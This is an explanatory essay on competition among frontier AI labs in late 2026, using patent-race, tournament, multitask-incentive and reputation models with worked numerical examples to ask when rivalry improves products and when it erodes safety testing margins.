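# Competition between AI labs: when it improves quality and when it cuts safety

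## What AI labs compete on, and what a safety margin is

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete for customers, for top places on benchmarks, and to be first to build systems much stronger than today's. Benchmarks are fixed tests, with rules for running them, that give competing products comparable scores. Competition usually brings better products and lower prices, and AI has had plenty of both. The worry is that it could also lead labs to cut safety testing. Checking a model for dangerous behaviour takes staff, computing power and time. Time is the hardest to spare, because a rival may release first during any week spent testing.

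### The contest in late 2026

Three American companies lead: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). None of them stays in front for long. On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 58 points. One day later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's model had scored 59. Three weeks after that, two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above all of Google's, although Google had by then released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

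The gaps between releases are short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a flagship that OpenAI had released less than eleven weeks earlier, on 3 September. OpenAI's president had called that model a "generational leap", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 5 February, according to release dates collected by the research group Epoch AI.

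Who is ahead also depends on the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon overtook Claude Opus 5.5 within four days on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes (Yang, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). But on the Intelligence Index, Argon was eight points behind Opus.

Open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, trail the leading labs. They publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Estimates of how far behind they are vary. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026, and in October its *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. Public tests probably understate the lag because developers can train on published questions,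 though the two sets of tests may differ in other ways too. Either way, the open-weight developers are close enough to matter commercially. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the best open models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

A lab that leads its rivals mostly gains customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which holds a stake in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that companies spend $177 billion a year on using AI. The three leaders take 69% of that, up from 50% a year earlier, according to a summary of the study by Yue (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Shares can also change quickly. Of the money that companies pay to connect their own software to a model, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. One of Menlo's partners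 concluded that the strongest models win most of the spending and that no lead is permanent. Menlo has an obvious interest in the first claim, but spending records from the payments company Ramp are consistent with it. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, finds that the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of AI spending by Ramp's customers in October.

Investors also value capability. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that the valuations of the leading private labs have roughly tracked the capabilities of their models, doubling about every six months. Having the strongest model presumably helps with hiring too, since many researchers want to work on it, but this effect is harder to measure.

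Some of these gains outlast the lead itself, and economists call these a first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues list several sources: early users supply data that improves the model, a better model helps the lab build the next one faster, and customers who have built their work around one product find it hard to switch. It is debatable how strong these effects are. For instance, if learning from user data levels off quickly, an early start helps much less.

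Buyers are benefiting from this competition. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra the same as Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that both prices are 20% below those of the models' predecessors.

### Score, usefulness and safety margin

"Quality" can mean a model's benchmark score, its usefulness to the buyer or its safety margin, and competition does not necessarily move all three in the same direction.

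Labs publish their models' scores on the release page, and outside firms publish their own results, often on the same day. If a model scores poorly, the lab itself soon loses sales.

Usefulness is how much of the buyer's own work a model gets done, at what price and with how much supervision. A buyer learns this by using the model, which takes longer than reading a table of benchmark scores and can give a different result. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too early and confusing replies, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. When a model isn't useful enough, the buyer loses fees and hours first, and the lab loses revenue later if the buyer leaves. In this market, that may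 happen quickly. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical-services firms, which can run their own trials.

The safety margin is the testing, safeguards and slack in the schedule that keep the chance of serious harm low. Slack gives staff time to investigate if a test turns up something odd two days before launch. Buyers see a little of the margin. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model: Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is for everybody, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply for access. But buyers cannot see how long a lab looked for dangers that the safeguards do not cover, or what it did about a borderline result.

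Choi and colleagues assume a test that never raises a false alarm but catches a dangerous model only some of the time. If labs use such a test on 100 new models, ten of which are dangerous, a full version that catches 80% of dangerous models stops eight and lets two through. A shortened version that catches 50% lets five through, so three more dangerous models reach the market. In both cases, each lab can truthfully announce that every model it sells passed its test, and customers could not detect the difference from that announcement or from the first weeks of use.

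Competition discourages faults that happen often, even those that people classify as safety problems. A coding agent that deletes files every week will lose its customers, much as a slow one would. But buyers have no experience of rare and severe failures.

A useful measure for rare events is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a model's hazard rate for a serious accident is 1% a month, the chance of a year without one is 0.99^12, or about 89%. A lab that runs this risk will most likely have no serious accident that year, and its managers may conclude that they tested more than enough. Economists also apply hazard rates to discoveries, where the event is a breakthrough.

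When an accident happens, the lab pays for only part of the damage. Suppose the accident does $500 million of damage and the courts make the lab pay $100 million, perhaps because much of the damage is hard to trace or because the lab has no more money. The other $400 million is the harm externality, the harm to others that the lab does not pay for. Choi and colleagues write it as *D* − *L*, total harm minus liability.

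### Two labs and a shortened test

With these numbers it is possible to see how rivalry might eat into the margin, and also when it would not.

Two labs are about to release similar models. If they release on the same day, they split $20 million of profit equally. Each lab chooses between the full test and the shortened one. The shortened test gets the model out sooner but adds three percentage points to the chance of an accident. The lab would owe $100 million for that accident, so the shortened test costs it $3 million on average. If only one lab uses the shortened test, it releases first and takes a larger share of the $20 million. If both use it, neither is first, and they split the profit equally again.

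Suppose being early shifts only $2 million from the slower lab to the faster one, which makes the split 60 to 40. Then suppose it shifts $5 million, which makes the split 75 to 25. The average payoffs, in millions of dollars with lab A's listed first, are as follows.

| Lab A's test | Lab B's test | Early release shifts $2 million | Early release shifts $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
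| Shortened | Full | 9, 8 | 12, 5 |
| Full | Shortened | 8, 9 | 5, 12 |
| Shortened | Shortened | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

With the small reward, lab A does best by running the full test, whatever lab B does. If B tests in full, A gets 10 by doing the same and 9 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 8 by testing in full and 7 by cutting too. B faces the same payoffs, so both labs test in full and keep their safety margin, even though each would like to be first.

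With the large reward, A does better by cutting its testing, whatever B does. If B tests in full, A gets $12 million by cutting and $10 million by not cutting. If B cuts, A gets $7 million by cutting and $5 million by not cutting. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs cut and get $7 million each, although they would get $10 million each if neither cut. The small-reward case shows that not every race between labs is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the race becomes one when the reward for being early exceeds $3 million, which is the lab's own expected cost of a thinner safety margin.

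Both results are Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two labs both charge $8, and either would lose too many customers at $10 and lose money on every sale at $6. Neither has a reason to change its price alone, so $8 for both is an equilibrium. An equilibrium may not be good for any player, as in the case of the two labs that end up with $7 million each.

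Some games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose being early gains a lab $2 million, but being late costs it $5 million because some of its customers go to a third company. If its rival tests in full, a lab gets $10 million by doing the same and $9 million by cutting testing, so it tests in full. If its rival cuts testing, the lab gets $5 million by testing in full and $7 million by cutting, so it cuts too. Both labs testing in full and both cutting are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues find cases like this in their model and call the bad outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.

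The table omits the harm to people outside the two labs. Each shortened test adds three percentage points to the chance of $400 million in harm that no lab pays for, which is $12 million on average. When both labs cut, they lose $6 million between them and everybody else loses $24 million. If a lab had to pay for the full $500 million of damage, cutting would cost it $15 million on average, more than the $5 million reward. Full liability may be too high, however, because a lab does not capture all the benefits of its model either. For a single lab without rivals, Choi and colleagues show that if buyers gain a dollar for each dollar the lab earns, the right liability is half of the harm. Liability at that level would still be enough to stop the labs from cutting tests in this example.

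These cases differ only in market structure, meaning the number of firms, the gaps between them, how they share the rewards and who bears the losses from failures. Counting the firms leaves out most of this, because three labs a year apart, each with a third of the customers, make a very different market from three labs a week apart whose leader has nearly all of them.

Rivalry can also change how hard a lab works, which the table leaves out. Suppose a lab spends 100 staff-weeks on each new model, 20 of them on the safety margin. If a strong rival appears, the lab might hire more people and spend 120 staff-weeks, still with 20 on the margin. Buyers would then get a better product and the margin would be as large as before, though a more capable model may need a larger one. Or the lab might stay at 100 staff-weeks and move ten from the margin to the product. Buyers would see an improvement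 in both cases, and most of them could not tell which had happened. The question is which features of a market decide whether the extra work on the product is new effort or is taken from the safety margin.

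## Patent-race models from 1979: how rivals change the speed of research

Economists asked whether rivalry makes firms work harder long before AI labs existed. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms innovate to win temporary monopolies, so they need the prospect of high profits. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains little from a new product because it replaces sales the firm was already making. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) discusses these arguments alongside Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 argument that a monopolist may innovate to keep rivals out.

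For example, suppose a monopolist earns $6 billion from its present product and would earn $10 billion from a better one. Inventing it would gain the monopolist $4 billion, whereas a newcomer that took over the whole market would gain $10 billion, which is Arrow's point. But suppose instead that a newcomer with the better product would share the market, with each company earning $3 billion. The monopolist then gains $7 billion by inventing first, because it earns $10 billion instead of $3 billion. The newcomer would gain only $3 billion, so the monopolist has the stronger incentive to invent.

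These sums leave out the race itself, in which nobody knows who will succeed or when. Economists began to model that part in 1979.

### One payment at the start

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered a number of identical firms that all want to make the same discovery. Each firm pays an amount *x* once, at the start. The payment buys a hazard rate *h*(*x*), where the event is now the discovery and not an accident. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth *V* and the others get nothing. If *r* is the interest rate and *a* is the combined hazard rate of the firm's rivals, its expected profit is

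*V*·*h*(*x*) / (*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*)) − *x*

Without *r*, the fraction would be *V* times the firm's chance of being first. A firm with a hazard rate of 2 whose rivals' rates total 3 wins 40% of the time. Including *r* in the denominator lowers the value of the prize to account for the wait.

The firm keeps raising *x* until one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings. Setting the derivative of the profit to zero gives this first-order condition, in which *h*′(*x*) is the hazard that an extra dollar buys:

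*V*·*h*′(*x*)·(*r* + *a*) / (*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*))² = 1

A new rival raises *a*, which has two opposing effects. The firm is less likely to win, which makes research less attractive. But its rivals are now more likely to win between them, so the firm can take more from them by speeding up. The first effect is larger whenever the firm's own hazard rate is below *r* + *a*. This is always true with two or more identical firms, because no firm's hazard rate can exceed its rivals' combined rate. Each further entrant therefore lowers spending per firm.

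Let *V* = 10, *r* = 1 and *h* = √*x*, with money in billions of dollars and time in decades, so that *r* = 1 is an interest rate of about 10% a year. For a single firm, the condition becomes √*x*·(1 + √*x*)² = 5, which gives √*x* ≈ 1.116 and spending of $1.25 billion. With two firms, it becomes √*x*·(1 + 2√*x*)² = 5·(1 + √*x*), which gives √*x* ≈ 1.059 and spending of $1.12 billion each. The rival therefore makes each firm spend 10% less. But because two firms are looking for the discovery, the expected wait, which is one divided by the total hazard rate, still falls from 9.0 years to 4.7.

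Adding a second firm can instead raise spending per firm if the prize is large, which in this example means more than about $22 billion. With a prize of $100 billion, a single firm spends $9.3 billion, two firms spend $12.3 billion each, and three firms spend $10.5 billion each.

### A cost that runs until somebody wins

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption, so that a firm pays *x* per unit of time until one of the firms makes the discovery. They also allow for an entry fee, which is zero in what follows.

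 Expected profit, written π, is then

π = (*V*·*h*(*x*) − *x*) / (*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*))

Setting the derivative to zero gives (*V*·*h*′ − 1)·(*r* + *a* + *h*) = *h*′·(*V*·*h* − *x*). Dividing both sides by (*r* + *a* + *h*) turns the right-hand side into *h*′·π, and the condition simplifies to

*h*′(*x*)·(*V* − π) = 1

A firm that makes the discovery gains *V* but gives up its place in the race, which was worth π. A new rival lowers π, so the net gain from winning, *V* − π, rises and the firm spends faster.

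With the same numbers as before, a single firm has π = 5.37 and spends at a rate of $5.4 billion a decade. When a second firm enters, π falls to 2.81 and each firm spends $12.9 billion a decade. The expected wait falls from 4.3 years to 1.4.

The form of the cost matters because it determines how a rival affects what a firm expects to spend. If the firm pays everything at the start, a rival only lowers the firm's chance of winning. If the firm pays as it goes, a rival also brings the end of the race nearer. The firm then expects to make payments for less time, so a high rate of spending is less of a commitment.

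The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, points out that one concerns a firm's total spending and the other its rate of spending, and that the expected total can fall while the rate rises. That happens here, with each firm's expected spending over the whole race falling from about $2.3 billion to $1.8 billion. In both models, adding a second firm also makes the discovery come sooner.

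Vickers also modelled firms with both kinds of cost, which pay for laboratories at the start and for researchers until somebody wins. Another rival could then either raise or lower spending. An AI lab has both kinds of cost, since it commits to data centres years ahead and pays salaries every month. But it can use the chips it already has to serve customers one month and train a new model the next, so it chooses its pace of research continually. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs in roughly this way, with each one devoting a constant share of its computing power to research. That share is assumed, not measured from any lab's budget, but ongoing spending seems to describe the choice between going faster and going slower better than a single payment does. If so, Lee and Wilde are the better guide to how a new rival changes a lab's pace.

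### When a race is too fast

A faster discovery may still cost more than it is worth. The table compares two rival laboratories with two under one management, which sets their spending to maximise combined profit.

| Form of cost | Who is searching | Spending per laboratory | Expected wait | Combined expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | One firm | $1.25 billion | 9.0 years | $4.03 billion |
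| One payment | Two rivals | $1.12 billion | 4.7 years | $4.55 billion |
| One payment | Two under one management | $0.60 billion | 6.5 years | $4.88 billion |
| Running cost | One firm | $5.4 billion a decade | 4.3 years | $5.37 billion |
| Running cost | Two rivals | $12.9 billion a decade | 1.4 years | $5.62 billion |
| Running cost | Two under one management | $3.2 billion a decade | 2.8 years | $6.42 billion |

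Two rivals together do better than one firm alone, because returns to spending diminish within each laboratory and two laboratories give two chances of success. But rivals spend about twice as much as a joint management would when they pay once, and four times as much when they pay as they go. They overspend because each counts its whole improved chance of winning as a gain, although part of it is the other's loss. Loury proved that, for a fixed number of firms, each one invests more than is best for society. He also found that too many firms enter if research has increasing returns at first.

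*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) likewise found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* adds that having too many firms can make total research excessive even when each firm does less than it should.

Rivals may also choose the wrong projects. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that society benefits whoever solves a problem, but each researcher wants to be the one who solves it. Suppose two labs each have a 50% chance of making a discovery worth $10 billion, and split the prize if both succeed. If they use the same method, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of a discovery is 50% and each lab expects $2.5 billion. If one lab switches to an unrelated method,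 the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75%. Society gains $2.5 billion on average, but the lab that switched gains only $1.25 billion and its rival gets the rest. If the new method costs an extra $2 billion, the lab will not switch, although society would be better off if it did.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that rivals may take too little risk, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin argue that they take too much, because only the best result earns the prize. In both papers, "risk" means uncertainty about how well a project will turn out, not danger to other people.

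These results assume that the prize equals the value of the discovery. Inventors usually capture only part of that value, which tends to make research too slow. With a prize of $10 billion, the two racing firms in the example above would be going at the right speed if the discovery were worth about $21 billion to society as a whole in the one-payment case, or $33 billion in the running-cost case. Whether a race is too fast therefore depends largely on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the winner, which can't be calculated from the models.

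### Races in which firms can see each other

In the models so far, no firm is ever ahead, because one that has searched for ten years has the same chance of success next month as one that started yesterday. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) argue that such a contest is not really a race, and they let experience raise a firm's hazard rate.

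Suppose a race is profitable for one firm but loses money for two if both stay to the end. Firm A starts a week before firm B, and both learn at the same speed. Once a firm has enough experience, it is so close to success that it would stay in whatever its rival did. A reaches that point a week before B. B then knows that A will not leave, and B would lose money by staying, so it drops out. Both firms can work this out in advance, so B never starts. A week's lead therefore gives A a monopoly, even though B might have won by luck.

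The result changes if a follower can overtake the leader. This can happen when research has stages, because a firm that is behind on experience may complete the first stage early, and its rival may then give up instead. It can also happen when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In Fudenberg and colleagues' example of such a delay, a firm can take one step per period at low cost or two steps at more than double the cost, without seeing what its rival is doing in that period.

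Suppose the prize is $20 billion, a single step costs $1 billion and a double step costs $3 billion. A firm alone with four steps to go takes them one at a time and pays $4 billion. Two firms that are level with four steps to go both take double steps, so they finish in half the time and pay $12 billion between them. If one firm is one step from the end and the other is two, both randomise. The follower gives up 80% of the time and otherwise takes a double step, while the leader takes a double step 70% of the time. A follower two or more steps behind gives up at once, and the leader goes back to single steps. The sooner firms see a rival's progress, the smaller the gap at which the follower quits.

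Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached similar conclusions in models where firms move in turn. Vickers explains that whether a firm is "far enough ahead" to make its rival give up depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficient its research is. An incumbent that mainly wants to stop its rival from winning has an additional advantage.

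Harris and Vickers (1987) added chance to those models in *Racing with Uncertainty*. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. People seem to behave in much the same way. In a laboratory experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random in patent races. Players who were level made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least.

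By this reasoning, AI labs that release competing models within days of each other are in the most intense part of a race. It is less clear that labs further back should give up. Patent-race models have a single prize at the end, whereas an AI developer sells each model along the way and can earn money from second or third place. Open-weight developers, for example, are still competing although they are months behind.

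The lead has also changed hands repeatedly in AI. Vickers models when this happens, using a series of patent races in which the winner of one starts the next with a better product. Intense competition in the product market can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can produce leapfrogging. This is roughly because, when price competition is fierce, a small advantage is worth a lot to the leader and a follower earns little by drawing level. Frequent changes of leader therefore don't prove that competition for customers is at its fiercest.

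### The inverted U

Evidence from whole industries is harder to interpret. The best-known result comes from *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which studied British industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower at both ends, forming an upside-down U.

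Their explanation depends on the gap between firms. Suppose a firm with a clear lead earns $10 million, its follower earns nothing and two level firms earn $4 million each. A level firm gains $6 million by moving ahead, and a follower gains $4 million by catching up. If fiercer competition cuts the level firms' earnings to $1 million each, moving ahead gains a firm $9 million and catching up gains it only $1 million. Fiercer competition thus encourages level firms to innovate and discourages followers. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to move ahead, so many industries stay level and more competition raises innovation. When competition is already strong, one of them soon takes the lead, so most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition lowers innovation.

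Later studies did not always find this curve. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American data. Correa (2012) re-examined the British data and found a break in the early 1980s, with a positive relationship before it and none afterwards. The relationship is hard to measure partly because a successful innovation raises margins, which makes them a poor measure of competition. Aghion and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using policy changes, such as privatisation, that altered competition for reasons other than innovation. Gilbert had already called the subject controversial in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006).

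The curve is poor evidence that any particular number of AI labs is best. The mechanism is better supported, because the race models and the laboratory experiment also link effort to how close the rivals are.

### A prize for any product that arrives first

In all of these models, the winner's product works and harms nobody. The prize doesn't depend on how the firm won it, and spending only speeds up research. A lab that raised its hazard rate by hiring more researchers would look identical to one that raised it by dropping its safety tests. The models therefore predict how fast firms go, but not how safely. Later work adds a risk of disaster. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, a single accident can end the profits of every firm.

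The older models allow a rough estimate of how much money a firm loses by delaying release for a safety test. Suppose that, after making the discovery, a firm must test its product for three months before it can claim the $10 billion prize, and that a rival would release without testing. For a firm with no rivals, the delay costs three months' interest, or about $0.25 billion. In the two-firm race with running costs, there is also a 9% chance that the rival makes the discovery during those three months and takes the prize, which raises the cost of the delay to about $1.1 billion. If firms instead pay for research once at the start, the rival is slower and the delay costs $0.5 billion.

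## Tournaments and reputation: what happens to effort that nobody measures

The first firm to finish wins a patent race, but AI labs also win customers by scoring higher than rivals that released in the same week. Economists call a contest a tournament if its rewards depend on rank rather than absolute performance. Tournament models, first used to explain pay inside companies, give a formula for how hard contestants work. Extending these models to include a second kind of work that doesn't affect rank shows what may happen to a safety margin.

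### How a prize for rank sets effort

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of a promotion to president, even though their skills have not. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explain the raise as a prize that makes junior managers work harder for years in the hope of winning it.

In their model, two contestants each produce *μ* + *ε*, where *μ* is effort and *ε* is luck. The one with the higher total gets *W*₁ and the other gets *W*₂. Effort costs *C*(*μ*). If the rival's effort is *μ*′, a contestant expects to earn

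*W*₂ + (*W*₁ − *W*₂)·*G*(*μ* − *μ*′) − *C*(*μ*)

Here *G* is the chance of winning, which rises with the contestant's lead in effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives (*W*₁ − *W*₂)·*g*(*μ* − *μ*′) = *C*′(*μ*), where *g* is the probability density of the difference in luck. Two identical contestants choose the same effort, so the lead is zero and the condition becomes

*C*′(*μ*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂)·*g*(0)

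The term *g*(0), the density at a tie, measures how much one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning when the contestants are level. If each contestant's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then *g*(0) is about 0.28/*σ*.

Suppose two labs compete on a benchmark where luck affects each lab's score with a standard deviation of four points. The winner earns $100 million more than the loser, and raising the score by *μ* points costs *μ*²/2 million dollars. One more point raises a lab's chance of winning by about seven percentage points, which is worth $7 million. Each lab stops when another point would cost more than that, after gaining about seven points and spending about $25 million. Since both labs do the same, each still wins only half the time.

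The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. Paying both labs an extra $50 million would make them more willing to enter the contest, but they wouldn't try any harder to win it. Halving the gap to $50 million halves their effort to 3.5 points. Doubling the noise has the same effect, because a point of effort then decides the contest less often.

Less noise makes the labs compete harder, but only up to a limit. With a standard deviation of two points, the formula gives 14 points of effort at a cost of $99 million, for a prize that each lab wins half the time. Either lab would do better by not trying, so this is not an equilibrium. Lazear and Rosen point out that such contests work only if chance affects the outcome enough.

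Rivals try less hard when they are unevenly matched. If one lab starts eight points ahead, *g* falls to 37% of its value at a tie, and both labs cut their effort from 7 points to 2.6. The leader wins 92% of the time. In the patent-race models, the leader works harder than the follower, but here both reduce their effort equally, because an extra point is equally unlikely to change the result for either. Lazear and Rosen suggest that an employer could give the weaker contestant a handicap, as golf clubs do, but nobody in the AI market can do that.

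Competition for workers stops an employer from making the prize gap too large, because the employer has to pay them for the extra effort it causes. Among AI labs, nobody sets the gap; it results from the separate decisions of thousands of buyers and investors. If many of them pick whichever model is at the top of a leaderboard, a one-point lead can earn a lab far more than the extra point is worth to users.

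### Pulling a rival down

A contestant can also win by lowering the rival's score. In the first example, taking a point off the other lab is worth the same $7 million as gaining one. If rewards depended on absolute scores, it would be worth nothing. Lazear (1989) argues in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that where pay depends on comparisons between colleagues, smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour, so some pay compression is efficient. This supports the common claim by personnel managers that equal pay is good for harmony, even if it annoys the best workers.

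Sabotaging a rival lab would usually be illegal, but labs have the same incentive to refuse to help a rival, which is legal. Suppose a lab finds a way to test for dangerous behaviour that takes less staff time. If it shares the method, its rival saves enough time to add a point to its own score. Sharing then costs the first lab $7 million in expected winnings, or $3.5 million if the prize gap is half as large. A larger prize gap therefore discourages labs from sharing safety work, even when sharing would make both models safer.

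### Two kinds of work and one score

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with schools that pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect such teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

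A simple version of their model fits an AI lab. The lab puts effort *a* into its score and effort *m* into its safety margin, at a total cost of (*a* + *m*)²/2. If each unit of *a* earns *p* and each unit of *m* earns *s*, profit is

*p*·*a* + *s*·*m* − (*a* + *m*)²/2

One more unit of either kind of work costs *a* + *m*, so the lab puts all its effort into whichever pays more. Suppose a unit of score work earns $7 million, as in the tournament, and a unit of margin work earns $5 million by avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. The lab then chooses *a* = 7 and *m* = 0, even though margin work pays almost as well. Cutting the reward for score work to $6 million leaves *m* at 0. Cutting it to $4 million moves all the effort to the margin, with *m* = 5 and *a* = 0.

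The result is this extreme because the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. If the cost is instead (*a*² + *m*²)/2 + *a*·*m*/2, they are only partial substitutes, and the original rewards of $7 million and $5 million give *a* = 6 and *m* = 2. Raising the score reward to $9 million then reduces *m* to about 0.7, so a bigger prize for the score still reduces the margin, but gradually.

Sometimes the two kinds of work help each other, which reverses the effect. With a minus sign in front of *a*·*m*/2, raising the score reward from $7 million to $9 million increases *m* from 11.3 to 12.7. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find that the case for rewarding test results is stronger if teaching the basics makes the rest easier to teach. Some AI work is probably like this. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could improve both its score and its safety, while waiting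 another two weeks for test results helps only with safety.

If work on the margin earns nothing and nobody does it unpaid, weakening the rewards for the score only reduces *a*. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for fixed pay depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus. Suppose a lab's staff will do four units of work for a plain salary and divide it however the lab asks, perhaps two units on each task. If the lab adds a bonus of 7 for each unit of score work, they do 11 units on the score and none on the margin. If a high-scoring model without a safety margin is worthless, the plain salary is better.

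Weaker rewards for the score are therefore a good remedy when the two kinds of work compete and nobody can measure the margin well enough to reward it, provided that people would look after the margin to some extent anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time or penalize them for finishing late. A homeowner can't easily check the quality of the work, and a builder in a hurry might do it badly. Commercial contracts, where quality is easier to specify and check, often include such clauses.

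Another of their remedies is to give one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another employee the rest, on a fixed salary. A lab can do this with a separate safety team, but the company still decides the team's size and whether to delay a release until the team has finished, and the market rewards the company for its score. An employer can also restrict the competing activity instead of paying for the neglected one. A minimum testing period would do this, because labs could no longer gain time by cutting testing below the minimum.

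Fast-food chains offer some evidence for the theory. Franchisees, who run a restaurant as their own business, keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants usually have no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager on commission would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to the chain. A franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to protect it. A lab has a similar reason to protect its own reputation.

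### What a reputation has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider buyers who cannot judge quality before they pay and cannot enforce a contract in court. If a firm cheats one customer, all the others immediately hear about it and stop buying. This threat does not prevent cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of an honest product, because the firm then makes no profit from honest sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers can foresee this, so they pay only for the lowest quality.

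To stay honest, a firm must be able to charge a premium over cost, so that it has future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler compare this extra profit to "protection money" that buyers pay. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) derives how large the premium must be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), also covers product attributes that buyers may not notice even after purchase, with safety features as an example.

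The condition for honesty is short. Let a firm earn an honest profit of *π* a year and save *k* a year by cutting quality. The discount rate is *r*, and *q* is the yearly chance that buyers detect the cut and leave for good. Cutting quality for one year gains *k*. With probability *q*, it costs the firm all its later profits, which are worth *π*/*r* today. The firm stays honest if *q*·*π*/*r* is at least *k*, or

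*q* ≥ *r*·*k*/*π*

Suppose a lab could save $5 million a year by testing less, and its discount rate is 10%. If it earns $10 million a year, a 5% yearly chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it earns only $1 million, the chance must be 50%. Below $0.5 million, even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

Price competition can easily move a lab from the first of these cases to the second. A lab with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million makes a profit of $10 million. If it has to cut its price by 9% and sells the same amount, its profit falls to $1 million. Falling prices alone don't show that this is happening, since costs may fall as fast.

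Rare failures weaken the check by lowering *q*. In the earlier two-lab example, the shortened test added three percentage points to the chance of an accident. If buyers can learn about the shortened test only from an accident, *q* is 3% a year and the lab must earn at least $16.7 million a year to stay honest. If the shortened test adds only one percentage point, the lab must earn $50 million. The deterrent is weaker in the second case, even if the accident would be far worse, because the accident is less likely.

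Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a lag. If buyers always discover a cut, but after three years instead of one, the profit needed to make honesty worthwhile rises from $0.5 million to about $1.7 million.

Suppose a careful lab has a 2% chance of an accident each year, and buyers abandon any lab that has one. The lab's future profits are then worth less, so to deter a lab earning $10 million, cutting safety must raise the risk of detection by six percentage points instead of five. Other threats to the lab's future have the same effect. If the lab sees a 30% chance each year of falling behind for good, the threshold rises from five percentage points to 20. In Klein and Leffler's extreme case, where everybody knows which sale will be the last, no price is high enough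 to keep the firm honest.

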